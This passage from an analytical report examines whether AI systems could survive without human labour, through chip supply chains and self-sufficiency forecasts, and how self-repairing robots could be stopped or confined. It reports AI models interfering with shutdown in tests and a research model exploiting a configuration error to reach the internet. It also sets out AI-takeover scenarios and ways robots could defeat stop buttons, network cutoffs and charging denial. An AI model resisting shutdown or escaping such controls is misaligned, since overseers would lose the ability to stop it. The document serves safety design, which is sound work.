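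Older computers were no easier to get. ServerNews' *NVIDIA повысила цены на модули Jetson* (2026) reports that Nvidia had already wound down sales of Jetsons with an earlier type of memory because it lacked components. An AI system planning to rely on simpler, older chips could not assume that anyone still made them.

The shortage also reached robots without any embargo or dispute. Robot makers simply had to compete for memory with much larger buyers.

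### From quartz to a processor

Robots could eventually cut gears and wind motors in a well-equipped workshop. Making a modern processor requires a much longer production chain, with about ten main stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mining | Miners dig up quartz | Many companies |
| 2. Smelting | A furnace heats quartz with carbon to produce crude silicon | Many companies, mostly in China |
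| 3. Purifying | Chemical plants turn the silicon into a gas, distil it and turn it back into a solid | A few companies reach chip-grade purity |
| 4. Growing a crystal | Machines pull a single large crystal from molten silicon | A few companies, using crucibles of very pure quartz, much of it from one town in North Carolina |
| 5. Making wafers | Saws slice the crystal and polishers make the slices almost perfectly flat | Five companies make most of them |
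| 6. Making masks | Electron beams draw the chip's pattern on plates | A few companies make the drawing and inspection machines |
| 7. Building the circuits | Machines print, etch and coat the wafer, layer by layer | TSMC, Samsung and Intel for the most advanced chips |
| 8. Making memory | Separate factories make and stack memory chips | Three companies for most AI processors |
| 9. Packaging | Machines join the processor and memory on a common base | Mainly TSMC for AI processors |
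| 10. Testing | Test machines find and reject faulty chips | Two companies make most of the machines |

Stage 7 is the hardest. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print with it. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light. Extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss then focus it. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, so the supply chain for one chip includes the supply chains for all those parts.

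A robot reliable enough to sort packages would be far too unreliable to make computer chips, because a wafer can go through more than 1,000 steps over three months in the factory. Suppose, as a simplification, that one bad step ruins a chip, though real faults are more varied. If each step works 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips survive. At 99.9%, only 37% survive, and at 99%, about one in 23,000.

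Few places can make advanced chips. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) puts TSMC's share of leading-edge production at 70% and Taiwan's share of advanced capacity at 92%, though the second figure is probably out of date now that TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. According to the paper, a new chip plant costs over $20 billion and takes five years to build. Existing plants can't easily replace one another either, because Samsung and TSMC use different processes for the same generation of chip.

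### Know-how that nobody has written down

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that machines and instructions would be enough to make chips. In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, he says that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. This is because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

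Chip companies' behaviour supports him. For years Intel had a policy called "Copy Exactly!" of building new factories to match existing ones as closely as possible, because engineers couldn't always tell which differences would affect the chips. In 2023, TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant because it couldn't find enough skilled people to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

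Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on this know-how while the staff are still there, since automating their work would be profitable. She adds that AI systems might become good enough at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee isn't sure the profits would be large. He expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and still need people partly to fix machines. If so, the jobs left for robots are largely repairs, which robots currently do worst. Cotra answers that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps it expand would be worth a lot.

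Trial and error would be slow if every full attempt took three months. An AI could test many settings in parallel and stop a run early when measurements looked bad, but this would waste wafers and chemicals, which might be in short supply. Training the AI on the know-how in advance would avoid much of this delay and waste. Lee's thought experiment is therefore a strong argument against an AI that loses its human workers suddenly and early, but a much weaker one if the AI has spent years running the factories alongside them.

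Small suppliers pose a harder problem, which Asterisk's interviewer, Clara Collier, raises with Cotra. Chip plants depend on thousands of suppliers, and nobody has much reason to automate a small firm that makes one chemical or pump seal. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs without special training for each one. Lee points out that the jobs are also scattered. If the supply chain needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that machines can't.

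Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people in it.

### Could a simpler chain do the job?

All of these figures describe an industry that people built to make huge numbers of chips as cheaply as possible. An AI that wanted independence could accept slow, expensive methods if they needed fewer suppliers. The index of vulnerability that Pirrone and colleagues propose leaves this possibility out:

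vulnerability = 1 − (F₁^α₁ × F₂^α₂ × … × F₅^α₅)

Each F is the capacity, from 0 to 1, to keep supplying one of five inputs: computing hardware, data, skilled staff, capital and energy. The weights α add up to 1. If any input falls to zero, the formula gives complete vulnerability however plentiful the others are, which is correct only if nothing can replace the missing input.

Printing with electron beams is an obvious replacement for ASML's machines. Laboratories already use beams to draw very fine patterns directly on wafers, without masks or extreme ultraviolet light. The drawback is speed. The time to draw one layer is

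time = dose × area ÷ beam current

An electron beam with a current of 10 nanoamperes would take about 40 days to write a pattern covering 350 cm², half of a standard wafer, at a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. An ASML machine could print the same layer on more than 140,000 wafers in that time, so no company could sell chips made with the electron beam at a normal price.

An AI that only wanted to replace its broken chips could manage with far fewer. Suppose it runs on 10,000 GPUs and loses 10% of them a year, the pessimistic rate from Meta's training run. It needs 1,000 new ones annually. If each wafer yields 30 working chips and has 20 layers fine enough to need the beam, about 73 beam machines working non-stop could keep up. Memory would add to this, because a GPU like Nvidia's H100 comes with about 40 memory chips that cover several times its area. The total might be several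 hundred machines, which is a lot, but nowhere near impossible. (The yield and number of layers are invented, and the calculation ignores the time to load and align wafers.)

So slow printing doesn't rule out a small, independent chip industry. Machines with many parallel beams would print much faster, but only a couple of companies make them, so using them would bring back the dependence the AI was trying to avoid. The other stages of chipmaking are a bigger obstacle. They require very pure silicon, precise etching and coating, clean air and water, and hundreds of steps that must each work nearly every time.

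Older chip designs would reduce these demands. The chips that control a robot's motors are simple, and many factories can make them. But running a large AI model on older chips might take tens of times as much electricity, and leave the system with more power stations and cooling equipment to maintain. Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU from 2012 does roughly one-eightieth as many calculations per watt as the H100 from 2022, partly because it calculates at higher precision.

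Simpler designs would help more with a robot's body than with its computer. Lee says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. The lunar factory in the NASA study needed far less soil when its machines used fewer elements.

Some people online have suggested that a single robot could build a crude second one from old car parts, and the two could build more. Others reply that each generation would be clumsier than the last. If each robot builds 1.5 others before it wears out, but every generation is 10% less productive than the one before, the number of working robots peaks at 2.7 times the original in the fourth generation, then falls. If productivity held steady, the number would keep growing until the scrap ran out.

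### Living off what already exists

An AI cut off from new parts would have a large stock of old ones, if its robots could reach them. Chips would probably last longest. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, probably an underestimate, and 10% fail every year whether or not they are in use.

| Chips the AI needs | Time until too few are left |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 22 years |
| 100,000 | 44 years |
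| 10,000 | 66 years |

Each tenfold cut in the number of chips the AI needs makes the supply last another 22 years. The longer estimates are doubtful because the failure rate would eventually rise as solder joints, capacitors and other small parts age. Keeping spare chips switched off, cool and dry would help them last longer. Either way, a modest AI would be unlikely to run out of chips within a few years, and its power and cooling would probably fail first.

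Hands would run out much sooner. The roughly 14,000 humanoids made in 2025 had about 28,000 hands, assuming two each. If 1,000 robots worked at a time, wore out their hands in about 40 days (the middle of the range given earlier) and took replacements from the others, the supply would last about 18 months. More robots were made in 2026, which would extend this, but 1,000 humanoids could not run a power grid, let alone a chip industry.

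Industrial robots are a much larger source of parts. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.7 million of them in factories at the end of 2024. If each has six joints, they contain about 28 million motors with precision gears, enough for a million robots with as many body joints as Optimus. Many of the gears would be far too heavy for a humanoid, and fitting them would take a lot of machining. But the arms could also stay in place and do useful work with simple grippers, which last longer than fingers.

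Even a million scavenged humanoids would be a small workforce compared with the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess, especially if each did half as much work as a person. They might keep a few data centres and solar farms running for years. To also replace the chips, they would need to build one of the simpler supply chains described above before their hands and gears wore out.

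## Forecasts of when machines could do without human labour

An AI system that relied on existing chips and robot arms would eventually run out of working ones. To keep running, it would need machines that could replace everything that wore out, including themselves. Forecasts of when such machines might exist range from within a few years to never.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry behind them, that could make copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This requires full closure, in labour as well as parts. At first the AI systems could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. After that they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations.

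AI systems that could do all the necessary work might still not meet this definition. If people were still maintaining the power stations when they all died, the systems might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects companies to automate the whole chain as soon as they can, since that would make production faster and cheaper. She thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

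Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she described three milestones on the way to full automation. Each depends on what would happen to an industry's output if people, or AI systems, stopped working in it.

| Milestone | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output would fall steeply, but not to zero |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people |
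| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left |

Farming hasn't reached even the first milestone. Tractors and combine harvesters let a farmer grow much more, but they would stand idle if all the farmers stopped work.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, their suppliers and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could probably learn physical jobs from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then depend mainly on building enough robots and putting them to work.

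Adequacy in AI production is a slightly weaker condition than self-sufficiency. If chip factories running without people made 100,000 chips a year while 300,000 broke, production would be adequate but not self-sufficient, because the AI population would shrink. AI systems could also reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it, and people would probably be just as unwilling to hand over a chip factory.

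### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

In the 2026 Asterisk conversation, Timothy B. Lee predicted a much longer wait for self-sufficient AI, with a median of 50 years. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10% and the chance of it never arriving at 10–20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is their "brains", as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful, and factories already produce thousands of them a year. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind human ones. The human hand has many touch sensors and very fine control, and a human body can work for decades. He contrasts this with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

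The records of robot hands support Lee on this point. Hands that reach their rated limit after a month or two of heavy use need better materials and mechanisms, though smarter software might help by making them grip more gently.

Lee's caution also comes from watching simpler robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where the company Starship was using small wheeled robots to deliver lunches. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects that maintenance and reliability cost too much for a business with thin margins. He thinks it would take 10–20 years to go from a fully capable humanoid prototype to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots.

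Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if production of good humanoids were doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way, but said repair was a separate problem.

A rough calculation suggests that robots could be much less durable than people and still become numerous quickly. The world made about 14,000 humanoids in 2025. If production doubled every year, the total ever made would pass 20 million in 2035 and 100 million in 2037. The number in working order would reach those levels about one year later if each robot lasted only a year, and about six years later if each lasted only a week. But customers are unlikely to keep buying a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week, so production might never grow that fast.

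Cotra and Lee also disagree about the last few tasks that need people. Lee expects companies to keep choosing specialised robots, such as an arm bolted to the floor that does 90% of a job while a person brings it boxes. Such robots can be very profitable without ever fully replacing the person. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work. She also sees another route, in which very capable AI systems direct people and robots to develop tiny self-copying machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades.

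### How many people AI needs

Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems is mainly a starting point, and she would like researchers to track the number over time. If the true figure were 30 million and machines took over 99% of the work, AI would still need 300,000 people. At 99.99%, it would need 3,000. If the AI industry also grew tenfold, those numbers would be ten times as large.

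Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands while robots still needed any human help, because the remaining jobs, like those at the Chilean mine, would be spread all over the world.

He does expect a weaker milestone a decade or more before full self-sufficiency: an AI system that could make all of a society's important decisions and direct people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. The number could matter in an AI takeover because, as Cotra notes, a few thousand people would be easier to coerce or recruit than a million.

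### From directed workers to robot factories

Other forecasters have asked how quickly machines would multiply once they could do all human work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. At that rate, output doubles in about 2.6 years. The review gives about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen by 2100. It warns against high confidence because no one has tested the models under such conditions.

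Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems give them advice and coordinate their work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double output, better-run organisations could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. They round the total to a tenfold gain.
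2. **Autonomous factories.** Robots replace the workers and make more robots. No single robot needs to copy itself, as long as the factories can together make all their own machines.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things much faster, as bacteria multiply faster than large animals.

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate a doubling time of about a year at the start of the second stage.

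The first method compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital. If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten the estimate to a year or less because they expect AI to run the factories much more productively.

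The second estimate starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year. It would produce $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But a rapidly growing fleet would also need new factories, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheaper AI labour then lowers it to about a year.

The second method is weaker because it values robots' work at today's wages. Millions of robots competing for the same jobs would push those wages down, although they would also make robots cheaper to build. The note also gives inconsistent doubling times, on the order of a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Davidson and Hadshar call the work rough and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

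Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up with practice, with the robot population doubling between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three took six months each, and another three took three months each, the population would be 512 times as large after just over five years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doublings might eventually take days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. But those animals live on food that other organisms have already made, so they are poor evidence about a factory that starts with ore.

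### An economy that builds its own workers

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses much more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He assumes that such AI exists and can also operate robots. He doesn't forecast when it will arrive, and says that current systems are not close.

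A made-up economy with two industries shows how the method works. Mines produce metal, factories turn it into machines, and machines do all the work in both.

- Making one machine takes 10 tonnes of metal and 0.75 machine-years of factory work.
- Producing a tonne of metal takes 0.05 machine-years, so 10 tonnes take 0.5.
- Each new machine therefore takes 1.25 machine-years of work in total.

With 1,000 machines, the best arrangement puts 600 in factories and 400 in mines. The mines produce 8,000 tonnes of metal a year, exactly enough for the 800 machines that the factories can build. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, 100 of the new ones replace them and the other 700 add to the total. At that rate, the number of machines doubles in about a year.

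If each machine needs a human operator and there are only 1,000 operators, the 700 extra machines would stand idle, so nobody would build them. The economy would replace its worn-out machines and use its spare capacity to make things for people. Binder argues that this is roughly why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could also make the operators, reinvesting far more would be worthwhile.

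Binder does the same calculation with US government tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another. Other tables show how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his longer technical series, looks for the fastest steady growth rate g that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the output of each industry, and A gives the materials and services needed for each dollar of output. D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K gives the equipment. The last term is the output left for growth. The method comes from John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine described earlier.

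Binder adds the cost of the machines that replace workers. He assumes that a humanoid body costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. Allowing for harder mining and construction delays, he gets a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency, or nine months if they never stop. In his example where people also consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

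Upkeep would slow growth, but output would still grow very quickly. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in just over two years at today's level of plant use, which leaves a lot of room for the expense of replacing worn-out robot hands. Binder's main figures also assume that equipment wears out at the same rate however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points at the emergency level and 9 points with non-stop use.

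These results depend on robots being able to do all the repairs, including difficult ones such as fixing a seized pump. Binder has good data on how much equipment an industry needs to replace, but the tables can't show whether a robot could install the replacements.

### Starting with almost no robots

Annual doubling would begin some time after such AI arrived, because the economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. In the two-industry example, suppose only 100 of the 1,000 machines were in mines and the rest could not move there. The mines would produce enough metal for just 200 new machines a year, half of them replacements. The economy would grow by only 10% a year until enough new machines had gone into mining.

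Binder first estimates this delay with a simple formula in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The old economy invests a share s of its output in a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If each dollar of annual output requires k dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old one after

T = ln(1 + gk/s) ÷ g

This takes about five years if 13% of output goes into the new sector, and about twelve if only 0.1% does. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 means the new sector needs about seven more doublings, each taking roughly a year.

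Binder's fuller model covers 71 groups of industries and keeps people's consumption at today's level or above. Machinery and metal production double within months, but energy production takes about four years to double once and about two more to double again. The number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most, since people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

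In the model, an imaginary planner always makes the best investments for growth. Real investors would compete for the same parts and sometimes build the wrong factories, and Binder acknowledges that they might also be slow to start. But companies may build many robots before AI can do everything, which would shorten the delay.

Binder checks his robot numbers against Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, which mostly leaves out robots building other robots. He cites its finding that 5–15 million humanoids a year could be plausible by 2030 if demand rose extremely fast. To reach that from about 14,000 in 2025, production would have to double every six or seven months for five years. The same study found doubling times of 10–16 months for mature kinds of robot, so the 2030 figures are far from a default forecast.

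### Objections to rapid growth

**Some tasks may resist automation.** Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good point, though many of those workers would have to retrain or move.

Even a highly automated factory may stop soon after its last workers leave, so the economy could grow very fast well before AI could survive without people. Evidence for Binder's growth rates is therefore not, by itself, evidence for Cotra's date for self-sufficient AI.

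**Factories take time to build.** Binder's estimates allow for an average delay between spending and use of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He argues that the delay is about half the construction time, because builders spend the money gradually, and points out that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Chip plants can take five years, which would mean an average delay of two and a half years. At his growth rate of 0.59 a year, that delay would more than quadruple the effective cost of the plant's capital, because the same resources could have multiplied elsewhere in the meantime.

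A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that production of the most advanced chips might not be able to double every year. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital the economy needs, so the economy could build extra capacity to make up for delays. He conceded that there might be a bottleneck that the broad industry categories don't show.

A part's share of total spending is a poor guide to how much production would suffer without it, just as the share of its own mass that a machine can make is a poor guide to whether it can copy itself. A table of dollar flows can't show how quickly ASML could double its production of chip-printing machines. The basic growth calculation also ignores trade, which amounts to assuming that Americans could make everything they now import at a similar cost.

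**Energy could run short.** Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the world's oil. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning so much of them would badly damage the climate. He expects that switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Energy is a bigger problem for the fastest doublings that Davidson and Hadshar imagine. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that they may have underestimated how long a solar-powered factory would take to double. The factory must first collect the energy needed to make its copy, and today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate as much energy as their production used. Doubling in days would require panels that generated that much energy in days. Davidson and Hadshar calculate how many robots the Earth's sunlight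 could support, but that limits the final number of robots rather than how fast the number grows.

Binder expects government regulation to slow automation but not stop it, since any country that allowed it would grow rich and powerful while the others fell behind. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread use of AI in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. She notes that the industry is not heavily regulated and that people in it like new technology.

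Binder says that an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere". That may be true of its later stages, but the first factories would need advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from a handful of countries. Those countries could slow the start considerably if they agreed to, and getting them to agree would be easier than persuading every government.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because Binder makes a good case that growth could be rapid once AI can do all human work but mostly assumes that AI will reach that point.

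### Asking language models

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), a Japanese preprint, tried to estimate how hard it would be for an AI to survive without people by asking chatbots. It lists 21 technologies that the AI might need, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and self-replication. Yamakawa compiled the list from conversations with ChatGPT and his own knowledge.

Hiroshi Yamakawa then had language models rate each technology from 1 (solvable within a few years at most) to 5 (possibly more than a century away). They rated each technology in four situations: with people nearby, with remote human help, without people on Earth, and without people in space. In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased, and self-replication was among the hardest items. Yamakawa concluded that full independence from human support would probably take more than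 100 years at the current level of technology.

In the fifth run, Google's Gemini reversed the order, rating most of the technologies as easiest for AI systems alone in space and hardest with people there to help. An earlier Gemini run in a similar set-up had given the usual order. Yamakawa suggests reasons why space might be easier, such as plentiful sunlight and fewer regulations, but an unstable method is a simpler explanation.

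The agreement between the other four runs is weak evidence too. The models had learned from much of the same text, so they may have repeated common opinions. They did not examine supply chains or test any robots. The list also includes ethical judgement by human standards, which an AI could lack and still keep its power stations running. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much. The list may be useful as a checklist, but the ratings provide almost no evidence of when machines could do without human labour.

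### What to look for by the end of 2029

Cotra and Lee both said what they would watch over the next two or three years. Davidson, Hadshar and Binder did not, so the last two rows of the table are inferences from their models.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: self-sufficient AI more likely than not by 2036 | Robot hands and general-purpose robot software keep improving, and machines take over more jobs in chip and power production | Robot software stagnates, or AI still needs about as many people for the same output |
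| Lee: median of 50 years | Robots improve, but companies mostly buy specialised ones that need people beside them | Production of cheap, reliable humanoids takes off, even if their hands are poor |
| Davidson and Hadshar: three stages of growth | Workers directed by AI produce much more, and the robot stock starts to double in well under six years | AI directs many manual workers but their output barely rises |
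| Binder: annual doubling after full automation | AI that can do most remote jobs also proves good at operating robots, and investment shifts towards machine tools and robot factories | AI can do nearly all remote work, but robots still fail at ordinary physical jobs |

Binder's forecast is the hardest to test by 2029. If AI still can't do all human work then, the absence of an industrial boom won't show how fast one would be.

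Humanoid production is a simpler check on the robot route to Cotra's date. If it doubled every year from 2025, factories would make about 224,000 humanoids in 2029. If they made far fewer, production would have to grow even faster in the 2030s to reach 20 million robots by 2035, unless specialised machines did most of the work. A larger number would support her forecast only if the robots were doing useful work and needed less human repair per hour of operation.

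## What self-repair would change about switching robots off and confining them

Robots that do some of their own repairs will probably arrive well before robots that don't need people at all. Their owners will still need to be able to stop them, for example if a gripper traps someone's hand or the AI system controlling the robot no longer follows instructions. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so designers can't assume that a system will cooperate.

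Self-repair would probably weaken the slow ways of stopping a robot, but the fast ways would mostly stay as fast as they are now. A stop button works just as quickly on a robot that has a robot mechanic next to it. But the robot may not stay stopped, and an owner who wants to keep it off may care more about that than about how quickly it stops.

### Seven ways to stop or confine a robot

| Measure | How fast it acts | What it depends on | What self-repair changes |
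|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Under a second, or a few seconds for a robot that balances | Someone within reach and a working stop circuit | Nothing at first, but another robot might reset it |
| Remote command | Seconds | A network link and a computer that obeys | Little, unless a repair restarts the robot |
| Cutting the network link | Under a second, or not at all | Whether the robot stops when it loses the signal | Robots might relay the signal or mend the link |
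| Denying charging | Hours | Control of the electricity supply | Robots might mend or reconnect the charger |
| Denying spare parts | Weeks to decades | Control of stores and suppliers | Much weaker for simple parts, hardly changed for chips |
| Capture or damage | Minutes to hours for each robot | People who can safely reach the robot | Damage is much weaker, capture only slightly |
| Keeping robots away from tools and factories | In force from the start | Locks, fences and permissions | Matters more than before |

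The emergency stop on a factory arm is usually a red button that breaks the circuit feeding the motors. Springs then clamp the brakes, which electricity had been holding open. The signal doesn't pass through the AI model, so the button works whatever commands the model sends. The button stays pressed until someone twists or pulls it out, and the arm needs a separate command before it moves again. These precautions assume that only people can operate the controls. A robot that can unplug a wrist motor can probably twist a button too, so a fleet with robot mechanics needs a reset that requires a key or code the robots don't have.

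A remote shutdown command can reach thousands of robots at once, but it only works if a computer on each robot carries it out. If that computer also runs the AI model, the shutdown could fail because the computer crashes or the model doesn't comply. A small separate computer that only controls power to the motors is safer. Self-repair then makes little difference unless the robots can replace that computer or reload its software.

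Cutting the network link stops a robot whose model runs in a data centre, though it may finish its current movement first. A robot with its model on board may carry on. Designers can prevent this with a watchdog, a circuit that stops the motors unless it receives a signal several times a second. However, every Wi-Fi dropout then stops the robot too. In the Mori3 experiment, neighbouring modules passed data to one that had lost its radio. A fleet that could do the same might keep a robot connected after someone had disabled its antenna. Relays can't replace a signal that people have stopped sending, so it is better to cut the signal at its source.

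Switching off the charging stations takes longer to stop the robots. An Atlas with three charged spare batteries would have about 16 hours of ordinary work left. Robots that could repair a charger might also reconnect one that people had unplugged, so the shutoff switch should be further up the supply, for instance in a locked substation.

Withholding spare parts is the slowest measure for stopping robots, and self-repair weakens it most where robots can print a part or take it from a broken machine. Self-repair barely helps them replace chips, but a chip can last for years, so refusing to supply new ones wouldn't stop the robots quickly.

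If robots can repair each other, taking a robot away is better than breaking it, where people can choose. A robot with a broken leg stays where other robots can find and mend it, but locking a robot in a room keeps it from both its work and the robots that could repair it.

Confinement becomes more important because most repairs need a workbench, tools and parts. A robot that can't get into the workshop can still limp, but it can't fit a new motor. Owners could let robots do repairs only in one supervised room, which would preserve most of the savings and mean people had only one door to lock.

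### Damage against repair

An invented example shows how much repair could blunt an attempt to disable robots one at a time. A fleet has 1,000 robots, and each day people disable 10% of those still working. Without repairs, about 42 robots are left after 30 days. If robot mechanics return a disabled robot to work after two days on average, the number settles at

1,000 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 833

where 0.5 is the share of broken robots that the mechanics fix per day. With an average repair time of 20 days, the share is 0.05 and the fleet settles at about 333.

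The example assumes that parts never run out. At 833 working robots, people disable about 83 a day. If each repair takes one spare from a store of 1,000 that can't be refilled, the store is empty in about two weeks and the fleet starts to shrink. Damaging robots that can repair themselves, or cutting off their parts, is much less effective alone, but doing both still works because the damage uses up the spares.

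The example also treats all the robots as equally important. If only 20 of the 1,000 are repair robots, stopping those 20 ends the repairs. A fleet's owner should therefore be able to stop the repair robots separately, and should stop them first.

### Two large stops in 2026

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, recently had to confine its whole driverless fleet to city streets. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Nobody was hurt, and the cars still provide more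 than half a million rides a week on city streets.

California's ban restricted where Waymo's cars could drive but did not shut them down. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the ban came six days after the construction incident and that the department did not announce it until 17 November. Nearly all of that time went on deciding, since a company can change where its cars may go very quickly.

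It was also the second such pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo stopped its freeway rides, made corrections and gradually brought the rides back from late July. The department found that cars kept entering construction zones, so the corrections that were supposed to make it safe to end the first pause hadn't worked. A robot fleet that repaired itself and declared itself fit for service would raise the same problem, and outsiders would have less opportunity to check.

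Self-repair would have made no difference to the ban, because the cars weren't broken. The ban relied on Waymo needing a permit and on the cars' software following Waymo's commands.

OpenAI built a system called Control Room to stop AI models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese report, explains how it works. A monitoring model reads what the research model is thinking and doing, and if it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the computers running the model check its permission and reject the request. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to shorten it until the stop is immediate.

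OpenAI had reasons to build this. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus*, mentions an earlier alert that didn't lead to the expected stop. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. These dates come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarizes OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training and evaluation now pause automatically if a model reaches the internet.

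Control Room's most useful feature for robot designers is that it "fails closed", meaning that if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it is working again. The spring-loaded brakes on a factory arm work the same way, so a cut cable stops the arm. A robot whose stop equipment fails closed gains nothing by breaking it and has to leave it working to keep running.

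Thirty-five seconds would be far too long for a robot near people, because a humanoid walking at one metre per second would cover 35 metres in that time. Stopping a model's output also doesn't cut power to the motors, and a robot's on-board controller might keep following its last instruction. A central system like this could stop the model behind a whole fleet, but each robot would still need its own fast stop.

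### Why a humanoid can't just lose power

A bolted-down arm is safe to switch off because its brakes hold it still. A humanoid stays upright by making constant small corrections, so it falls over when switched off. Its legs may also fold under its weight, because joints with low gear ratios are easy to push back.

Locking the joints wouldn't prevent a fall. Treat the robot as a stiff rod 1.7 metres tall, leaning by just 1° when the power goes. It tips to 30° in about 1.4 seconds, and the top hits the floor at

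√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

or about 25 km/h. Anyone who had pressed the button because the robot was too close would be in the way.

Safety engineers divide stops into three categories. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled standstill and then cuts the power. Category 2 leaves the power on, so it doesn't qualify as an emergency stop, which has to end with the power off. For a humanoid, category 1 is usually the sensible choice because the robot can step to regain its balance and kneel or sit down before it loses power.

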